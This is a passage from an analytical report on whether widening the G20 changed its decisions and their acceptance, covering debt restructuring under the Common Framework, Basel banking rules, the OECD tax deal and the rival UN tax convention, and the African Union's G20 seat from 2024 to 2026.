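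Chad, Ethiopia and Zambia applied in early 2021 and Ghana in January 2023. Their cases went at very different speeds:

- **Chad** reached a deal in November 2022 with its government lenders and the commodity trader Glencore. It got little immediate relief, because higher oil prices had improved its finances.
- **Zambia**, which had defaulted in 2020, agreed terms with its government lenders in June 2023. They later rejected its first deal with bondholders as too generous to the bondholders, and Zambia completed a revised one in June 2024.
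- **Ghana** agreed the main terms with government lenders in January 2024, a year after applying, and exchanged its international bonds that October.
- **Ethiopia** waited longest. It reached an outline deal with government lenders in March 2025 and signed a memorandum with them in July, but still had no agreement with its bondholders at that point.

Ghana's case suggests that lenders became faster at restructuring debt with practice. But Zambia spent more than three years in default before it settled with its bondholders, and few other governments have wanted to go through the same process.

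Without the G20, the rich lenders would probably have used the Paris Club, an older group of mostly rich creditor governments that does not include China. Under the Common Framework, China and France co-chaired the committees for Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia. China might have agreed to joint talks in some other way, but the G20 gave China a procedure it had helped write.

The Common Framework is therefore a real change in what the G20 decided, but it came from including a lender. Borrowers had little say in the design. The African Union has since pressed for changes to the procedure, but it joined the G20 three years too late to influence the original design.

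### Which decisions depended on the wider membership

The table gives a judgement on each decision. "Without the wider group" means the G7 governments had acted alone or through bodies that already existed.

| Decision | What was carried out | Without the wider group | Outcome shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for the IMF, 2009 | Mostly credit lines from G7 states, little needed in 2009 | Most of it likely | Small |
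| Fiscal stimulus, 2008–09 | Very large, but mostly planned at home | Likely, including in China | No clear sign |
| Pledge against trade barriers | Seventeen members broke it within six months, with little effect on trade | Similar restraint likely under WTO rules | No clear sign |
| Seats on the bank-rule bodies, 2009 | All G20 countries admitted | Unlikely so quickly or so fully | Yes |
| Content of the Basel III rules | Stricter capital rules, shaped largely by the United States | Similar rules likely | Little sign |
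| IMF voting reform, 2010 | In force from 2016, with the US veto intact | A smaller shift likely | Yes, but modest |
| Debt payment suspension, 2020 | 48 countries postponed about $12.9 billion | Unlikely on this scale, since the G7 wanted other lenders to join | Yes |
| Common Framework, 2020 | Four countries applied by 2023, with long delays for most | Unlikely to include China on the same terms | Yes, mainly in which lenders took part |

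## Whether developing states accepted what the G20 decided

Since 2009, developing countries in the G20 have kept some of the promises they made to other members and quietly dropped others. Non-members have asked the G20 to consult them, applied its rules anyway, or taken the subject to another body. On corporate tax, many developing countries did two of these at once.

### How well members kept their promises

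The G20 Research Group in Toronto, whose averages Kirton relies on, picks a small number of commitments after each summit. Its analysts look for public evidence of what each member did about them before a cut-off date. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then average the scores and convert them to a percentage:

percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* puts members' average compliance with 13 commitments from the summit at +0.40, or 70 per cent.

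Daily Maverick's *SA rated worst G20 country in meeting key commitments* (2022) reported that South Africa came last on 21 commitments from the 2021 Rome summit, with a score of 50 per cent. A country that partly complies with every commitment and fully with none also scores 50 per cent, so the score does not mean that South Africa kept half its promises.

South Africa's result was low even for a developing member, but G7 countries have generally scored higher than developing members since 2008. Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye have often been near the bottom too. Developing members may accept the G20's decisions less than G7 countries do, but there are more ordinary explanations for their lower scores. Many commitments require new laws, spending or regulation, which are easier for governments with more money and staff. The analysts also depend on public information, so a government that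 publishes little may score lower than it deserves.

A country's score also depends on which commitments are assessed. For the 2022 Bali summit, the G20 Research Group and its partner, a Russian state academy, scored 15 of 223 commitments. With so few, one commitment can change a country's result by several points. A government also gets full marks for a law that it would have passed without the G20.

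Comparisons over time have similar problems. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* put compliance at 85 per cent for New Delhi, the summit that admitted the African Union. The fall to 70 per cent for Rio does not show that the larger group kept its word less well, because the analysts gave members thirteen months to act on the New Delhi commitments and only about six months for Rio. They also scored different commitments each time.

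The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that members don't simply ignore what they sign, but poor evidence that having seats makes developing members accept G20 decisions.

### What the small states asked for

The best-organised non-members are the small and medium-sized states of the Global Governance Group (3G). According to the *Statement by the Permanent Mission of Singapore during the Interactive Dialogue* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019), Singapore started the group because bodies outside the UN system had a considerable impact on the international order. That impact is a reason to deal with the G20 whether or not it has the right to decide.

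The 3G asked the G20 to consult non-members. According to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2012), it also sent the G20 two papers before the 2012 Los Cabos summit, one on green growth and climate change and the other on how the G20 and the United Nations should work together.

The Global Governance Group (3G) has gained fairly regular access to the G20. The past, present and future G20 hosts have attended the 3G's ministerial meetings, and Germany invited Singapore to the 2017 Hamburg summit as the group's chair. In September 2024 Singapore's foreign minister spoke for the 3G at a meeting of G20 foreign ministers, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). A year later South Africa and Brazil joined the 3G's ministers for what the Global Governance Group (2025) called an annual engagement.

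G20 decisions that changed because of the 3G are much harder to find. The 3G still has no seat of its own, and each G20 host decides whether to invite its chair. Its members may keep cooperating because they value early information and a chance to object. They also have few alternatives, since the G20 would go on meeting without them.

However, the 3G is not a good proxy for the developing world. Its 30 members include Barbados, Rwanda and Senegal, but also Switzerland, Luxembourg and New Zealand (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). These countries have little in common except their size and their exclusion from the G20, so their votes on tax are a useful test of how much exclusion matters.

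### Bank rules adopted without a seat

Whether non-members follow a rule is easier to observe in banking, because regulators either write it into national law or leave it out. Emerging economies in the G20 got seats on the Basel Committee in 2009, but most poor countries did not. Even so, 81 jurisdictions outside the committee reported steps towards at least one part of Basel III, according to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and developing countries*.

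The number probably overstates how widely the standards are accepted. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) found that most countries outside the committee apply them in a "shallow and highly selective" way. The paper blames the complexity of the rules, which developing countries have to modify heavily before using. Many of these countries also lack the credit ratings and credit records that the rules rely on.

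Regulators can choose how a bank's loans are weighted for risk, which affects how much capital the bank must hold. If the requirement is 8 per cent of risk-weighted loans, a regulator using the standardised approach might set the risk weight of a $100 million company loan at 100 per cent, so the bank would need $8 million of capital. Under the internal-ratings approach, the bank might use its own model to justify a weight of 50 per cent, and it would need only $4 million. The regulator would then need specialists to check that the model did not understate the risk.

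Kenya's central bank adopted the standardised approach but not internal ratings, according to Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries*. Its rules on how much ready cash banks must hold are also simpler than Basel III's, but arguably suit Kenyan banks better. This is sensible regulation, and it shows that a country without a seat can still decide how much of a standard to apply.

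An African government can adopt Basel standards without believing that the Basel Committee has the right to make rules for Africa. Jones and Zeitz found that regulators care about reputation and competition as well as financial stability. Politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya promoted international standards as part of plans to build financial centres. A government may also want to reassure foreign investors, or regulators in countries where its banks hope to open branches.

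A second study, *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz 2019), tested how the standards spread, using data on the adoption of Basel II, the previous version, in more than ninety jurisdictions outside the financial core. Its spatial lag models estimate whether a country is more likely to adopt a rule when the countries it has links with have adopted it. Regulators responded to the choices of regulators they were linked to through cross-border banks, professional networks or competition for capital. The kind of link mattered more than how open a country was to the world economy overall.

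Basel II came out before the 2009 expansion, so the addition of the G20's emerging economies cannot explain its spread. Some developing countries helped negotiate Basel III, which might have won it wider acceptance, but the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* describes their influence on it as unclear. Countries also had much the same reasons to adopt both versions. Outsiders' adoption of bank rules is therefore weak evidence for or against widening.

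### A tax deal open to more than 140 jurisdictions

From 2012 the G20's leaders backed work by the OECD on new tax rules to stop multinationals from moving profits on paper to low-tax countries, a practice governments had long complained about. Eight G20 members outside the OECD took part in the negotiations on an equal footing: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

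The OECD finished its main package in 2015 and created the Inclusive Framework the next year so that other countries could join the talks. Newcomers could take part as equals in later decisions, which the members made by consensus. But they first had to commit to minimum standards from the 2015 package, most of which they had not helped to write.

In October 2021, 136 of the framework's 140 members agreed to a further deal in two parts, called pillars. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join.

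- **Pillar One** would let countries tax part of the profits of the very largest multinationals according to where their customers were, even if a company had no office there. Governments would in return give up their taxes on digital services.
- **Pillar Two** set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. If a country taxed a company's profits less than that, another country could collect the difference.

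Pillar One's limits help explain why a developing country might refuse it. It would apply only to corporate groups with more than €20 billion in yearly sales, and only to their profit above 10 per cent of sales. The countries where their customers were located would share the right to tax a quarter of that excess.

An imaginary digital company with sales of €30 billion and profits of €6 billion would have €3 billion of profit above 10 per cent of sales. A quarter of that is €750 million. A country with 1 per cent of the company's sales could tax €7.5 million of it. At a corporate tax rate of 30 per cent, the country would collect about €2.3 million.

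Kenya introduced a digital services tax of 1.5 per cent of sales in 2021. With the same tax, the country in the example would already collect €4.5 million on the company's local sales of €300 million. Pillar One would bring in more only if the company's profits were above 30 per cent of its sales. This comparison leaves out the large companies in other industries that Pillar One also covered, but a government could reasonably conclude that it would lose money.

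A lack of seats therefore does not easily explain why the four countries refused the deal. They belonged to the Inclusive Framework, as did many developing countries that accepted the deal. As members, the four could refuse, but they had not obtained the terms they wanted.

### The vote for a rival treaty

At the New Delhi summit, the G20's leaders pressed for a treaty to put Pillar One into effect. Soon afterwards, on 22 November 2023, Nigeria asked a UN committee, on behalf of the African states, to adopt a resolution to start work on a separate tax convention. The committee, in which every UN member could vote, approved it by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions.

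The African states began this effort before the AU had a G20 seat and continued it afterwards. In the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 25th meeting* (2024), Nigeria's delegate presented the new resolution as an advance on one that the committee had adopted the year before. By a count of the roll call, 51 of the UN's 54 African members voted for the new resolution, and the other three did not vote.

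Before the main vote, Britain proposed changing "framework convention" to "framework", which would have kept the talks at the United Nations without committing them to a binding treaty. The committee rejected this by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions. The G20's developing members voted as follows:

| Country | British amendment | African resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | For | For |
| Brazil | Against | For |
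| China | Against | For |
| India | Against | For |
| Indonesia | Against | For |
| Mexico | For | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Against | For |
| South Africa | Against | For |
| Türkiye | For | Abstained |

All seven G7 countries voted for the amendment and against the resolution, as did Australia and South Korea. Russia voted the opposite way on both.

Ten weeks after chairing the New Delhi summit, India voted for a rival to the process the summit had endorsed. All eight countries that had joined the OECD's work as equals because of their G20 membership did the same. They had held G20 seats since 1999 and negotiated for years, but they were still not persuaded that the OECD should be the only place to write tax rules.

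Mexico and Türkiye, the two developing members that abstained, both belonged to the OECD. Full membership of the body that drafted the rules may have made them more willing to defend it. But two countries are weak evidence, and Chile and Colombia, also OECD members, voted for the resolution. Türkiye's delegate regretted that the text had so little consensus and said her country abstained as "a close partner of Africa", according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*.

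The roll call also allows a rough comparison between regions. Thirteen of the fourteen UN members in the Caribbean Community, which has no G20 seat, voted for the resolution, and the other did not vote. African states, which had just gained a seat through the AU, voted almost identically. Ten weeks was too short for that seat to change much, but the vote shows no sign that it made African governments more willing to leave the subject to the G20 and the OECD.

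Exclusion from the G20 also did not unite the countries outside it. Of the 3G's thirty members, 18 voted in favour, 9 voted against and 3 abstained. The opponents were New Zealand and eight European countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. So countries with similar complaints about the G20 voted according to their other interests, probably including how much they gained from the existing tax rules.

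### What the delegates argued about

The African states complained mainly that they had too little say. Nigeria's delegate told the committee that the British amendment would leave developing countries out of decisions on new norms. South Africa's delegate traced the problem to the time of the League of Nations, when most of today's UN members were colonies, and said rich countries had held a monopoly on tax rules ever since. She also raised the loss of money, saying that tax evasion and avoidance by companies accounted for about two thirds of the illicit financial flows out of Africa.

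The American delegate replied that 141 jurisdictions had contributed to the Inclusive Framework's negotiations and that deciding by consensus gave each of them "a real voice". But the 141 included territories such as Bermuda and Jersey, while about half of Africa's states had never joined. Consensus also worked differently for large and small countries. Kenya's refusal only left Kenya out of Pillar One, but an American refusal could stop it altogether, because it could hardly function without the United States, where many of the largest companies had their headquarters.

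Some states voted for the resolution without fully supporting the new treaty. According to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), Singapore voted for it to keep talking, but recorded its reservations and argued that the resolution had chosen a convention too early. Indonesia supported the resolution but still wanted the UN to build on the OECD's work. The 125 votes show that most states wanted tax talks at the United Nations, but those states did not necessarily reject everything the G20 had commissioned.

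Switzerland's delegate made the best argument against the resolution, warning that a process based on a simple majority would ignore some countries and might produce tax rules that were not widely applied. A convention that most developing countries consider legitimate could still raise little money if the countries where multinationals are based refuse to join. The UN process could therefore have broad support but weak compliance, which is the opposite of the OECD's problem.

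### Both tracks in late 2026

The full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 111 votes to 46, with 10 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations*, 2023). Opposition had softened by August 2024, when 110 countries voted for the terms of reference for the talks, eight voted against and 44 abstained. The EU's members had moved from voting no to abstaining, according to ICIJ's *UN votes to adopt roadmap for global tax convention* (2024).

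Argentina moved the other way. It voted for the resolution in November 2023, a few weeks before Javier Milei became president. It abstained the following August, then voted against the terms of reference in November 2024, when the UN's economic committee approved them by 125 votes to 9, with 46 abstentions. Argentina was a G20 member throughout, so the change of government explains the shift much better than G20 membership does.

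The United States left the talks in February 2025, but the other countries continued. By September 2026 the negotiators had drafts of a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). A sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November. Negotiators plan three more sessions in 2027 and are due to submit final texts to the General Assembly that September, according to Bajpai's *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (2026).

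The old divisions have persisted at the Nairobi talks. On the fourth day, Zambia, speaking for the African Group, proposed that countries "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices, rather than only "explore" them as the draft asked. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that follows the talks closely and supports a strong treaty, reports in *UN tax convention* (2025) that Mexico, Switzerland and several EU members opposed the change. India's proposed definition of harmful practices drew support from several regions.

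The OECD's deal has not collapsed either. Pillar One has not taken effect, but Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that in October 2026 the Inclusive Framework's members asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy. Many countries have adopted Pillar Two. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that other governments could charge on profits earned elsewhere, and the Inclusive Framework accepted this approach in January 2026. Seven countries thus settled a major change before the other members approved it, much as one would expect from the co-optation argument.

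Indonesia voted for the UN convention, but it has also issued detailed rules on how multinationals must register, file and report under the minimum tax, which the tax consultants Cakra and Nugroho (2026) describe in *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax*. The design of Pillar Two gives Indonesia a strong reason to apply the tax. If a company pays only 10 per cent on €100 million of profit there, the 15 per cent minimum leaves €5 million to collect. If Indonesia doesn't collect it with a top-up tax of its own, another country may. The number of countries that apply the minimum tax is therefore weak evidence of how many accept the OECD's right to write it.

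### Did inclusion fail, come too late or offer bad terms?

Most developing countries in the G20 and the Inclusive Framework, including some that had accepted the 2021 deal, voted for a rival process. Those votes support the view that inclusion failed. But "failed" is too strong if inclusion only had to make the rules workable, because governments that wanted a different forum still negotiated in the old one and often applied its rules.

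Inclusion may also have come too late. Countries that joined in 2016 had to accept standards that others had already agreed on, and Colombia's delegate asked for participation "without preconditions" in setting the agenda as well as in making decisions. This probably explains some of the resentment among the smaller countries, but it does not explain the votes of Brazil, India or South Africa, which had taken part since before the 2015 package was finished. An earlier invitation alone would not have been enough, unless these three had little influence despite joining early.

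Bad terms best explain why the four countries refused the 2021 deal, since they had the same formal access as many countries that accepted it. Terms probably also influenced the UN vote, because the African states expected a new convention to raise more money. But delegates also objected to who had written the rules, so a better offer from the OECD might not have satisfied them. The two complaints are hard to separate because countries with little influence tend to get worse terms.

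On balance, the terms of a decision seem to have mattered more to developing states than membership of the body that made it, and influence over the agenda seems to have mattered more than when they joined. The UN tax talks may eventually help to separate these causes. Eurodad, which coordinates campaigners on debt and tax, reports that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions think the draft protocols still rely heavily on the existing tax system. If African states ratify a convention with terms close to the OECD's, the choice of forum must have mattered a great deal to them. Rejection would mean that universal membership had not made up for terms they dislike.

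## What the African Union has done with its seat

When African states won the UN vote on a tax convention in November 2023, the AU had been in the G20 for only ten weeks. It has since taken part in all of Brazil's and South Africa's presidencies and most of the American one, which ends with a leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. AU representatives have attended meetings and spoken at them. It is harder to establish whether they changed G20 texts, since members negotiate in private. Any money, debt relief or votes that African countries would not otherwise have got should be easier to spot, and there are few such gains.

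### Who speaks for 55 states

At each kind of G20 meeting, a politician from one African country leads the AU's delegation, with help from the AU Commission, the organisation's permanent staff in Addis Ababa. The African Union's *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa’s 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026) sets out who does what:

| G20 meeting | Leads the delegation | Assists |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | Chair of the AU, a serving head of state | Chair of the Commission |
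| Foreign ministers | Chair of the AU's Executive Council | Chair of the Commission |
| Finance ministers and central bank governors | Chair of the AU's committee on finance | Commissioner for economic development |
| Other ministers | Chair of the AU committee on the subject | Commissioner for the subject |

The AU's chair changes every year. Comoros held it when the AU joined the G20, followed by Mauritania, Angola and Burundi, so a new president takes the seat at each summit. *The G20 and Beyond* (2023), from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that this rotation left the chair "ill-placed to front a coherent African position".

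The AU reduced the problem by choosing its sherpa from the Commission, since a commissioner can stay on when the chair moves to another country. In 2024 it chose Albert Muchanga, the commissioner for economic development, although some had expected the job to go to the economy minister of Mauritania, which then held the chair. In his stocktake for APRI, Dennis Matanda reads the choice as an endorsement of the Commission's central role. Muchanga has since left, and his successor, Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, is now the sherpa. Her deputy still comes from the country in the chair, and in 2026 that job passed from an Angolan diplomat to a Burundian one.

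The European Union also sends two people to summits, the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The Council president cannot hold national office at the same time, and Matanda considers the Commission president more influential. In the AU's delegation, by contrast, the head of state has more power than the chair of the AU Commission.

The larger difference between the EU and the AU is in what they can promise. EU governments have transferred some sovereign powers to the union and sometimes decide by vote, as Paul-Simon Handy of the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African think tank, points out in *Is Africa ready for meaningful participation in the G20?* (2023). The AU decides by consensus, and its Commission cannot make regulations or enforce treaties. If the G20's leaders agreed to cut tariffs on medicines, the EU could change the common tariff its members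 apply, while the AU could only ask 55 governments to change theirs. The AU's endorsement of a G20 text is therefore weak evidence that African governments will carry it out.

The AU's 55 member states also find it hard to reach consensus on subjects they have never had to discuss together. Handy asked what the AU's position was on North Korea's nuclear programme. Other sceptics noted that African states had split in United Nations votes on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Akinola (2024), in *Pessimism over the African Union's gaining membership of the G20 is misplaced*, replied that the same states agree on poverty, climate change and the reform of global institutions, which are closer to the G20's usual business. Almost every African state voted the same way in the UN tax vote, which supports his argument.

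A staff shortage seems to be the bigger obstacle. South Africa held at least 130 G20 meetings before its summit (SAnews, *President Ramaphosa briefs AU on G20 Leaders' Summit outcomes*, 2026), more than two a week. The AU has positions on most of the subjects but too few specialists to defend them line by line in working groups that meet in parallel, according to discussions at an April 2026 AU retreat reported in Alfaro-Pelico's *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States’ G20 Presidency* (2026). He recommends a permanent G20 unit with staff on loan from African finance ministries. Without one, he expects that "every presidency will open with the same scramble".

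### Brazil's presidency, 2024

The AU prepared quickly for its first year. By December 2023 a working group of member states' ambassadors had drawn up a framework for taking part in the G20, and in February 2024 the AU's leaders agreed on priorities meant to last three years. The AU lists six: faster progress on Agenda 2063 (its long-term development plan), reform of the international financial institutions, more agricultural output, a just energy transition, trade and investment for the continental free trade area, and a combined priority of better credit ratings and investment in vaccines and pandemic response.

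Matanda considers the AU's debut at the Rio de Janeiro summit a success. He finds several of the AU's priorities in the summit documents, including financial reform and climate resilience. The AU also lobbied for more low-cost loans and for a permanent African seat on the UN Security Council. Polity's *G20 summit ticks most of the African Union's boxes* (2024) similarly found that the declaration matched the AU's aims well, although a South African researcher it quotes thought peace and security were missing.

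The agenda's match with the AU's priorities does not show that the AU shaped it, because Brazil had its own reasons to include hunger, development and financial reform and would probably have done so if the AU had still been a guest. The Global Alliance Against Hunger and Poverty was also Brazil's initiative. Matanda credits the AU with a "crucial role" in its launch but does not identify anything in the alliance that the AU added or changed.

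The most tangible gain on his list is a 25th chair on the IMF's executive board, which gives sub-Saharan Africa another director to speak for it when the board considers loans. However, the IMF's members created the chair, not the G20, and it adds no votes, because each director casts only the votes of the countries he or she represents. The AU supported the change, as did many others.

Critics complained that the AU had been hard to notice in Rio and that the summit's many pledges to Africa came without programmes to carry them out. A few weeks later, Muchanga conceded that the AU had not reshaped the global economic agenda, but said that its membership was more than symbolic. That was a reasonable defence for a first year, since many of the pledges would have needed money from other members, who had no obligation to the AU.

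### South Africa's presidency, 2025

The next year should have been the AU's easiest, because an African country hosted the G20. South Africa put debt and the high cost of capital on the agenda because they mattered particularly to Africa, according to Global Policy Forum's *Solidarity, equality and sustainability?*. The cost of capital is what governments and companies pay to borrow or attract investment, and many Africans believe that credit rating agencies push it up by exaggerating the risk of lending to their countries.

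In October, the finance ministers agreed on the G20's *Ministerial Declaration on Debt Sustainability* (2025). Debt was the only subject at that month's meeting on which all the ministers, including the American one, agreed on a text, according to *G20 recommits to debt relief* (Miolene and Saldinger, 2025). The G20's *Chair's Summary* (2025) covers the rest of the meeting.

The ministers made ten commitments, and the leaders repeated them almost word for word in Johannesburg in November. They promised to keep strengthening the Common Framework, called for more openness about debts, and noted that lenders could voluntarily use clauses that pause repayments after a disaster. None of the ten sets a sum, a deadline or a duty for creditors. Iolanda Fresnillo of Eurodad found "absolutely nothing new" in them. Her criticism is largely fair, although the ministers did agree that it was important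 to "enhance the voice of borrower countries", and 14 African borrowers had put their case to the G20 in March at a side event hosted by South Africa and the African Development Bank.

The texts were weaker on the cost of capital. South Africa had proposed a commission on the subject, but the G20 never set it up, according to *Africa's Moment*, published by the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA. The heading of the debt chapter in the G20 (2025) leaders' declaration includes "cost of capital" in brackets. In the chapter itself, the leaders note that many poor countries "face high financing costs" but do not commit anyone to lowering them. A panel led by South Africa's former finance minister Trevor Manuel had recommended a new G20 initiative to refinance debt and more regulation of rating agencies, the ISS reported. The leaders received the panel's report, but the debt chapter contains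 neither measure.

The leaders did agree several things specifically for Africa:

- They welcomed a second phase of the Compact with Africa, running to 2033, with a new World Bank fund to support it. Zambia and Angola joined.
- They supported the AU's own agricultural programme and its free trade area.
- They welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform between the G20 and the AU to promote computing power, training and data on the continent.
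- They called for a larger UN Security Council with better representation for Africa and other regions.

The Africa Engagement Framework was supposed to be South Africa's most lasting success, keeping Africa on the finance ministers' agenda until 2030. Daily Maverick (2025) called its endorsement "a signal achievement" and listed five priorities, including a lower cost of capital. But the leaders described the framework as a "menu of potential priority focal areas" from which each presidency would choose, so a host with no interest in Africa could choose nothing. South Africa offered staff and money to support the work, assuming it would be at the meetings.

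### How much was the AU's doing?

Most of the traceable proposals came from South Africa. It proposed the engagement framework and the commission, appointed the Manuel panel, and heard from the borrowers. *National Treasury on South African Presidency G20 Finance Track* credits the launch of the framework partly to a report by the African Development Bank. These accounts mention the AU mainly as an organisation to consult. African leaders met President Cyril Ramaphosa the day before the summit and commended his G20 presidency for holding meetings in Addis Ababa, Cairo and Abuja, according to the South African Presidency.

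The AU and South Africa were also hard to tell apart. The Lowy Institute's *Show or substance?* warned that the continent's priorities could suffer if the AU let others see it as South Africa's proxy. Ramaphosa later told the AU's leaders that his country had hosted the summit "but all of Africa shares in its success". The remark was gracious in sharing the credit, but South Africa had probably done the work.

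The G20 Research Group's *Goals Set and Met for the 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (2025) gives a rough score for how well the summit met each member's goals. The AU scored 75 per cent on its five goals, below the average of 80. South Africa scored 79 and the EU 80. Japan scored highest, at 89, and only the United States, at 70, scored lower than the AU. With so few goals per member, differences of this size mean little, and members that ask for less can score well more easily. Still, nothing in the scores suggests that the AU did unusually well at a summit designed around Africa.

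I think the Johannesburg texts would probably have looked much the same if South Africa had hosted without the AU as a member. The AU's seat may have made it easier to present South Africa's proposals as the continent's, which helps somewhat in a negotiation, but I know of no paragraph in the texts that depended on the seat.

### The American presidency, 2026

The following year came close to a test of that guess. The AU kept its seat, but the host did not invite South Africa and had very different priorities. If the AU had been responsible for much of the 2025 agenda, some of that agenda should have survived.

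ISS's *Has the AU successfully taken Africa’s G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026), by Peter Fabricius, reports that the Trump administration cut the G20 programme back to growth and prosperity and dropped almost all of South Africa's work on development. South Africa had held about 25 ministerial meetings, while the United States planned four. Most of what was cut mattered to the AU, though a shorter calendar should suit a delegation with few specialists.

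The AU held a retreat in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in April to agree on common positions. Channel Africa's *AU to convene G20 retreat in Equatorial Guinea* noted that some Africans wanted the AU to boycott the Miami summit in solidarity with South Africa. The AU decided to keep participating. Belobe told the meeting that Africa should secure "the greatest possible outcomes" from the year while looking forward to "the restoration of regular order" under Britain in 2027.

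The AU restated African priorities in the host's terms. According to Alfaro-Pelico, it told the working group on "energy abundance" that abundance in Africa begins with universal access to electricity. In the trade group, where Washington wanted to discuss excess industrial capacity, the AU answered that Africa has about 2 per cent of world manufacturing and can hardly be the cause of the excess. It asked for more minerals to be processed in the countries that mine them. In the innovation group, it argued that AI would help African hospitals and farms only if they had reliable power, affordable internet access and data in local languages.

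This was sensible diplomacy for a member that could not change the agenda. It is also the best evidence so far that the AU can take its own positions without an African host setting the agenda. But Alfaro-Pelico describes what the AU asked for and gives no example of another member giving way.

The retreat was also meant to adopt a roadmap for the year. Priyal Singh of the ISS says it produced one, but the AU does not seem to have published it. Without a public list of the AU's aims, outsiders cannot compare what it wanted in 2026 with what it got. Negotiators often have good reasons to hide how far they would compromise, but they have fewer reasons to hide their aims.

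### What the AU agreed to in Asheville

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. They failed to agree on a joint communiqué, so the host issued the US Treasury's *G20 Chair’s Statement* (2026). A footnote records that all members present agreed to it except China, which objected to four of its 17 paragraphs:

- Paragraph 4 expresses concern about disruptions to energy trade and calls for free navigation through the Strait of Hormuz and an end to ongoing wars.
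- Paragraphs 10 and 11 ask countries with large trade surpluses to rely less on exports, and ask the IMF to monitor such imbalances more closely.
- Paragraph 13 reaffirms the Common Framework and calls for "fair burden sharing" among creditors.

According to Fabricius, the AU agreed to all 17. This is consistent with *China dissents as Bessent says 19 finance ministers agree* (Hussein, 2026), in which Treasury secretary Scott Bessent counted 19 members as agreeing on cheap exports. The G20 has 21 members, and leaving out South Africa and China gives 19.

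The statement does not contain the word "Africa" or mention the Africa Engagement Framework, which was launched less than a year earlier. Fabricius calls the passage on the Common Framework the only developmental item, though the ministers also backed financing for fertiliser supply and listed "high costs of capital" among the obstacles to growth in their economies. They included no measure to reduce those costs for poor countries. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, counted 41 commitments, four of them on development.

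The AU may have assented simply because it agreed. African borrowers want faster debt restructuring, and the ministers acknowledged the need for it. African manufacturers compete with cheap Chinese goods, so the AU may well have welcomed pressure on China to export less.

Burden sharing is more complicated. Suppose a country owes $4 billion to China and $6 billion to other governments, and needs to cut the total by 30 per cent, or $3 billion. If all lenders accept the same percentage cut, China gives up $1.2 billion and the others $1.8 billion. If China accepts only half its share, $0.6 billion is missing. The borrower gets less relief only if the other lenders don't cover that gap, but it may lose months either way while the lenders argue. The AU therefore had a real interest in paragraph 13, but a smaller one than China's fellow creditors had.

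The paragraph would also have needed China's agreement to achieve much, because China is the largest government lender to many of these countries and can slow a restructuring whatever the other members sign. The AU supported a text on debt, the subject that matters most to African finance ministries, that China, the most important creditor, had rejected.

The other reading is that the AU was too weak to object. This fits paragraph 3 best, where the ministers welcomed "the successful streamlining" of the finance track. In *G20 ministers fail to agree on a unanimous communique*, Kanth (2026) reads "streamlining" as a euphemism for dropping subjects that matter to developing countries, and Fabricius asks whether the AU can really have been happy with it. Fabricius also doubts that the AU liked paragraph 4, since the United States was complaining about a blockade that its own attack on Iran had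 helped to cause.

China had just objected to individual paragraphs and had its dissent recorded. The AU could have done the same with paragraph 3, at the risk of annoying a host that had already shut out one African member. But every other member present also accepted the statement, including much stronger members such as Germany and the EU, whose ministers had criticised American tariffs at the same Asheville meeting. Some Western governments had also privately found South Africa's agenda unwieldy.

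I think the AU probably agreed with the paragraphs on debt and trade imbalances and reluctantly accepted the one on streamlining. Fabricius suggests a third possibility, that the AU and like-minded members chose to stay quiet during the American presidency and resume the argument under Britain's. He sees a risk that later hosts could take a year of silence to mean that Africa expects nothing more from the G20.

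### Is the seat a token?

European analysts told the ISS off the record that the AU could end up legitimising the rich countries' dominance without shaping what the G20 decides. The Asheville statement is consistent with this co-optation argument, because the AU, a new member, endorsed a text that drops its own priorities.

AU officials reject the charge but accept the standard behind it. Willy Nyamitwe, the deputy sherpa from Burundi, said at a retreat in Malabo that the AU should measure success by its "tangible impact" on industrialisation, debt and growth rather than by its presence. Equatorial Guinea's foreign minister told the same retreat that Africans were now "actively co-authoring" global decisions. The record fits Nyamitwe's view of influence as a goal better than the minister's claim that Africans already have it. Some African leaders may have wanted less. The ISS found that many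 of them stress representation and visibility rather than influence, and the seat has already provided both.

Other defenders ask for patience. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The G20 and AU–EU relations amidst global fragmentation*, Paula Assubuji called the Johannesburg summit "a crucial step forward, but not yet the transformation" and said it was too early to know whether Africa's visibility would lead to lasting change. This view is reasonable, since the IMF voting reform that the G20 agreed in 2010 took more than five years to come into force, even though China, India and Brazil all pressed for it. An AU proposal from 2024 might need as long to produce any money or votes.

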